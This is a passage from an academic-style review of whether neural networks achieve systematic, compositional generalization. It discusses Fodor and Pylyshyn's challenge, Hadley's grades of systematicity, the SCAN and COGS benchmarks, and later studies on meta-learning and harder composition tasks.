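Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as electronic circuits run a program. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for network theories: a theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by implementing a "language of thought" is not an alternative to that language.

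Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns what people can do once they know a language, so it sets no limit on how many examples a learner may use. It also makes an exception for vocabulary. Knowing what "cat" refers to does not help anyone work out what "deciduous conifer" refers to, so they think people learn individual words much as they would memorize a phrase book, one entry at a time. In their sense, a network is unsystematic if it has learned both "jump" and "twice" but cannot interpret "jump twice", not merely because it is slow to learn "jump".

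### Hadley's three grades

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, connected systematicity to learning by asking where each word had appeared in the training data. Hadley distinguished three grades, which a 1994 article developed further:

| Grade | What the network can handle |
|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which every word has a position it also had somewhere in training |
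| Quasi-systematic | The same, and also sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", if "Tom" has been the object of a simple sentence in training |
| Strong | New sentences in which a word has a position it never had in training |

High accuracy on randomly chosen test sentences is usually evidence of only the weak grade of systematicity. Hadley's example is a network by St. John and McClelland that interpreted 97% of 250 new sentences correctly after training on 1,750 others. The language had ten nouns and ten verbs, so each noun occurred in a given position in 200 of the 2,000 possible sentences. A noun could have been absent from that position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set, which is extremely unlikely if the selection was random. The same reasoning applies to the recurrent network that scored 99.7% on a random split of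 SCAN.

In COGS, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in the test, which fits Hadley's strong grade exactly. "Jump" is harder to classify because it appears as a verb in training, but never next to a modifier or another command, so its grade depends on how finely one divides positions.

Hadley argues that people reach strong systematicity. In an imagined example, a child at the zoo hears "this is an otter" and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one", using the noun as a subject for the first time. Hadley accepts that most children need to hear a new word several times, but points out that they need not hear it in every position.

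### The argument from one example, premise by premise

Lake and Baroni concluded from the "jump" test that their networks could not extract systematic rules. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data show the rules for words such as "twice".
2. A learner that had these rules would apply them to "jump".
3. The network does not apply them to "jump".
4. Therefore, the network has not learned the rules.

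The training data fit both the general rule for "twice" and a narrower rule that excludes phrases with "jump". This ambiguity affects any rule learned from examples, and it does not make the narrow rule reasonable. The adults who learned "zup" had similarly limited evidence, and most still chose the general rule, but they already knew how languages work.

A learner that knows the rules would apply them to "jump" only if it had reason to treat "jump" like "walk". In SCAN it has some reason for doubt, because "turn" follows a different pattern from the other verbs. "Walk left" means LTURN WALK, while "turn left" means only LTURN. This difference affected accuracy, which consistently rose when Loula and colleagues removed commands such as "turn around right" from their tests. A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own could treat it like the phrase "turn left", which is also a complete command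 for one action but cannot take another "left" or "right". Lake and Baroni concede that the test is arguably "too opaque for a computational model".

Uncertainty about the class of "jump" affects only commands that give it a direction, because "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after" apply to all phrases in the same way. By a count from the grammar, 992 of the 7,706 test commands use "jump" without a direction, as in "jump twice" or "jump and walk left". Lake and Baroni's best network got about 92 test commands right. Even if all of those were among the 992, the network would have got fewer than one in ten of the 992 right. Uncertainty about the word's class therefore cannot explain most of the failure.

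The recurrent networks of 2018 failed to use a new word in new combinations. The convolutional network failed much less, and networks that had trained on enough other verbs did not fail, so any conclusion has to specify the network and its training data.

The failure on "jump" does not prove that the network lacked general rules, because it could have had the rules but lacked a good embedding for the word. The failure on "around right" is better evidence, because every word was familiar.

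### When a test is fair

A test of rule use should give the learner enough information to recognize which rules apply. In *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) compare testing a learner without this information to expecting someone to use "zork" correctly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. They also propose a separate grade of systematicity for words that never appeared in training, a case Hadley's grades do not cover.

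In one experiment, a network learned to rewrite logical formulas, turning "p implies q" into "not p, or q" and back. The symbols p, q, r and s stood for statements. The network was trained on the 126 inferences without s and tested on the 162 that contained s. It answered all 162 correctly in each of five training runs.

The network did not have to discover what kind of symbol s was. A separate network had learned to represent each symbol together with its class, and it produced a representation for s once it was given the class "statement". The result shows that a network can use an entirely new symbol correctly when it is given the symbol's class. But the task was small, and Niklasson and van Gelder call their model too crude to be a serious model of human abilities.

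In the "jump" test, the network has to infer the class from only three similar verbs. Patel and colleagues' networks could infer it from a hundred, so the original test is better described as very demanding than as unfair.

If Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts are right that deep properties of the COGS tasks explain where models fail, a score of zero may reflect ambiguity in the training data as well as the network's limitations. To compare networks with people fairly, researchers would then need to give people the same evidence and account for what they already know about language.

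### Whether a gradual curve counts against rules

Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise in accuracy on "jump" as evidence against rules. But a learner could have perfect rules and be unsure which words they cover. Suppose it starts with a probability q that "jump" belongs to the same class as "walk". Suppose also that each new command with "jump" is certain to fit the pattern if it does, and has a probability r of fitting if it does not. After k commands that fit, the probability that "jump" belongs to the class is

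q / (q + (1 − q)rᵏ).

With hypothetical values q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this probability is 10% with no composed commands, 18% with one, 64% with four and 97% with eight. If many such learners each accepted the class with this probability, their average accuracy would rise gradually with the number of composed commands, even though every learner had all the rules.

A gradual average is therefore compatible with rules, but the results of individual networks are harder to reconcile with them. A learner that followed rules would either accept "jump" into the class and get everything right, or reject it and fail on every command that gives "jump" a direction. The results of Bastings and colleagues' runs were too similar to be a mix of these two outcomes, although there were only three runs. A learner might instead accept "jump" with only some modifiers, but then its errors should cluster around particular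 modifiers. The errors of Dessì and Baroni's convolutional network were spread almost evenly over all the words.

The words in the "around right" test were familiar, so uncertainty about a new word also cannot explain why accuracy rose gradually there. "Left" and "right" mirror each other everywhere else in SCAN, which suggests that "around right" mirrors "around left", although the training examples might not have settled this.

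A network that improves gradually with more examples may differ from an ideal rule-user but still resemble people. McClelland and Bybee argue in *Gradience of Gradience* that language has all degrees of regularity and that gradual differences are inherent in how people represent, process and learn it. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow for exceptions such as idioms. Someone can know "kicked" and "bucket" without knowing what "kicked the bucket" means. SCAN has no such exceptions, so it rewards a stricter use of rules than English does.

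### Underestimated ability or practised patterns

Later results support the view that the 2018 experiments underestimated networks. Changing the training procedure, the network design or the number of other verbs raised accuracy on "jump", often by a large amount, without adding examples of the word. Lake and Baroni's own data contain similar evidence. In a separate test with longer outputs than any in training, their best network averaged 20.8%. It reached 60.2% when they kept it from ending its answers too early, so some of its apparent failure to compose came from this early stopping.

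Lake and Baroni made the strongest claim for networks when, in 2023, they presented the success of their meta-learning network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Willkomm and colleagues reply that this success depends on how closely the test resembles the training. They rank the possible evidence for rule use from weakest to strongest:

- **Benchmark evidence** is high accuracy on a test set that researchers built in the same way as the training set.
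- **Behavioural evidence** is continued success when researchers change one aspect of the task at a time, such as the length of a query or the form of a rule.
- **Grammar-level evidence** is an explicit set of rules that researchers recover from the network's internal computations and that correctly predicts its answers.

They classify the 2023 result as benchmark evidence. In the languages reserved for checking the networks, about 74% of the queries were of four kinds on which both of their own networks scored above 90%, so the easiest queries dominated the average. Their own tests provide behavioural evidence, and the networks failed many of those tests.

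A learner's dependence on training does not by itself show that it is unsystematic, because everyone's success depends on what they have learned. Failures on kinds of rule that never occurred in training are therefore only moderate evidence against systematicity. Stronger evidence is that a network answered both parts of a query correctly but got the whole query wrong, although its length and both of its rules were familiar. This is close to the situation that Fodor and Pylyshyn said does not occur in people.

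Willkomm and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can show that a network does not use rules systematically but cannot prove that it does, because proof would require grammar-level evidence. Tang and colleagues' analysis of how a Transformer applies a single function does not meet this standard, since it does not recover a whole grammar. But the standard is stricter than the one researchers apply to people. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that human thought is systematic from what people can say and understand, without recovering a grammar from the brain. If behaviour is sufficient evidence for people, sufficiently varied behavioural tests should also count as evidence that a network is systematic.

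### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds are systematic. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are things and R is a relation between them. A speaker could store the sentences as a list and use all four without error, but the list would not explain why every speaker who knows three of them also knows the fourth. Analysing the sentences into a, b and R explains this, because anyone who can combine these parts can form all four.

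A similar problem affects the usual definition of compositionality, that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. *Compositionality decomposed* points out that a system formally satisfies this definition even if it treats every sentence as a single part. The paper attributes some of the dispute over whether networks are compositional to disagreement about what "compositional" means. It replaces that single question with five tests, including ones for new combinations, longer inputs and synonyms.

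The paper also describes an experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained many networks to apply memorized tables in sequence. The networks differed in their random starting weights, and only a very small fraction of them learned a compositional solution. Their design evidently allowed them to behave systematically, but neither the design nor the training data guaranteed that they would.

Symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that someone could write a symbolic grammar in which *a* can only come first and *b* only second. But they argue that this requires an extra restriction, and that a symbolic system without one is systematic by default. The explanation therefore relies on a preference for simpler grammars as well as on symbols.

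Networks designed to treat verbs as interchangeable explain systematic generalization within SCAN. But their designers had to list those verbs, so a critic could say that they had built a symbolic system out of a network, which is the other horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

Researchers already disagreed in the 1990s about how much an explanation has to guarantee. In *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Hebbian Connectionist Learning*, Hadley and Michael Hayward described a network that they offered as a basis for explaining how people understand words in new positions, within a limited range of sentences. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa rejected the explanation. Hadley replied in *Explaining Systematicity* that many accepted scientific explanations could not meet Aizawa's standard.

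Another defence is that networks need only be as systematic as people, who also make mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a mistake does not show that someone lacks an ability. A person might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of an unpleasant experience with someone named Bill. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly note that people often understand difficult sentences better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that limited memory or attention caused the difficulty.

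Matching people is a reasonable goal for a model of human behaviour, but the evidence for a match covers only a few kinds of question. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make the network's errors on their new queries, but they did not test people. Some of these errors, such as those that depended on which colour a word stood for, would be surprising in people. Even a complete match would not explain why people are systematic.

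### What current tests leave out

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that three simplifications make the usual tests too narrow. Many tests use parts that hardly affect one another, many measure generalization mainly by length, and many state in the input which actions to perform and in what order. SCAN belongs to the last group, since a command such as "jump twice and walk" already describes the solution.

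Qi and colleagues designed a task without these simplifications. A network receives two boards of 36 digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift or swap whole rows and columns, or rotate a block of four digits, so a later move can undo part of an earlier one. Any series that produces the target board counts as correct.

Researchers trained seven Transformers on 30 million examples with solutions of one to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6% of new examples generated in the same way as the training data. It solved 55.3% of a second set, in which the researchers deliberately included combinations of moves that partly cancel out. Solution length does not explain the gap, because the network solved only 54.3% of the examples in the second set with five to eight moves, which are lengths covered in its training.

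The gap nearly disappeared when Qi and colleagues either limited how much the moves affected one another or gave the network all the moves except the last. They conclude that tests with either simplification miss an important part of systematic generalization.

This broader task makes failures harder to interpret. A learner could understand every move and how moves combine, yet fail to find the right sequence among an enormous number of possibilities, just as a chess player who knows all the rules can miss a winning move. The results show that success on tests like SCAN does not carry over to solving problems, but they are weaker evidence about whether a network can interpret a new word in a new combination.

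### Whether missing systematicity explains the need for data

Lake and Baroni suggested that a lack of systematicity probably contributes to networks' need for very large training sets. This is plausible because a learner that can apply rules to new combinations needs fewer examples. In a hypothetical language with 1,000 verbs and 100 modifiers, a learner that had to see every pair would need 100,000 examples, while one that could combine words freely after one example of each word would need 1,100.

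Actual networks fall between these extremes. Lake and Baroni's network could carry out most unseen SCAN commands after training on about 840 randomly chosen ones, while most adults could use a language of seven invented words after 14 examples. Unlike the network, the adults already knew a language, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from systematicity.

Lake and Baroni's direct evidence, their translation test with "daxy", is weak because the result did not hold under Bastings and colleagues' training procedure.

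If the conjecture is right, networks that learn words more systematically should need less data. Wang and colleagues' small networks fit this prediction. They trained on far less text than a much larger language model but matched it at recognizing where a new word belonged. That result concerns only one ability, though, so it is little evidence of how much text a network needs to learn everything else about a language.

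Adding a dictionary to a network nearly solved the "jump" test, but it only slightly improved translations of sentences containing a word the network had seen only once. Learning to use rare words was evidently only part of what the network still lacked.

Networks also need data for reasons that have little to do with combining words. As Fodor and Pylyshyn observed, vocabulary has to be learned piece by piece, and a learner can't work out what "otter" means from the rules of grammar. Training also seems to be an inefficient way to store a word. The results on recent Korean words suggest that language models can often use information from one example in the prompt, but have difficulty retaining it through training.
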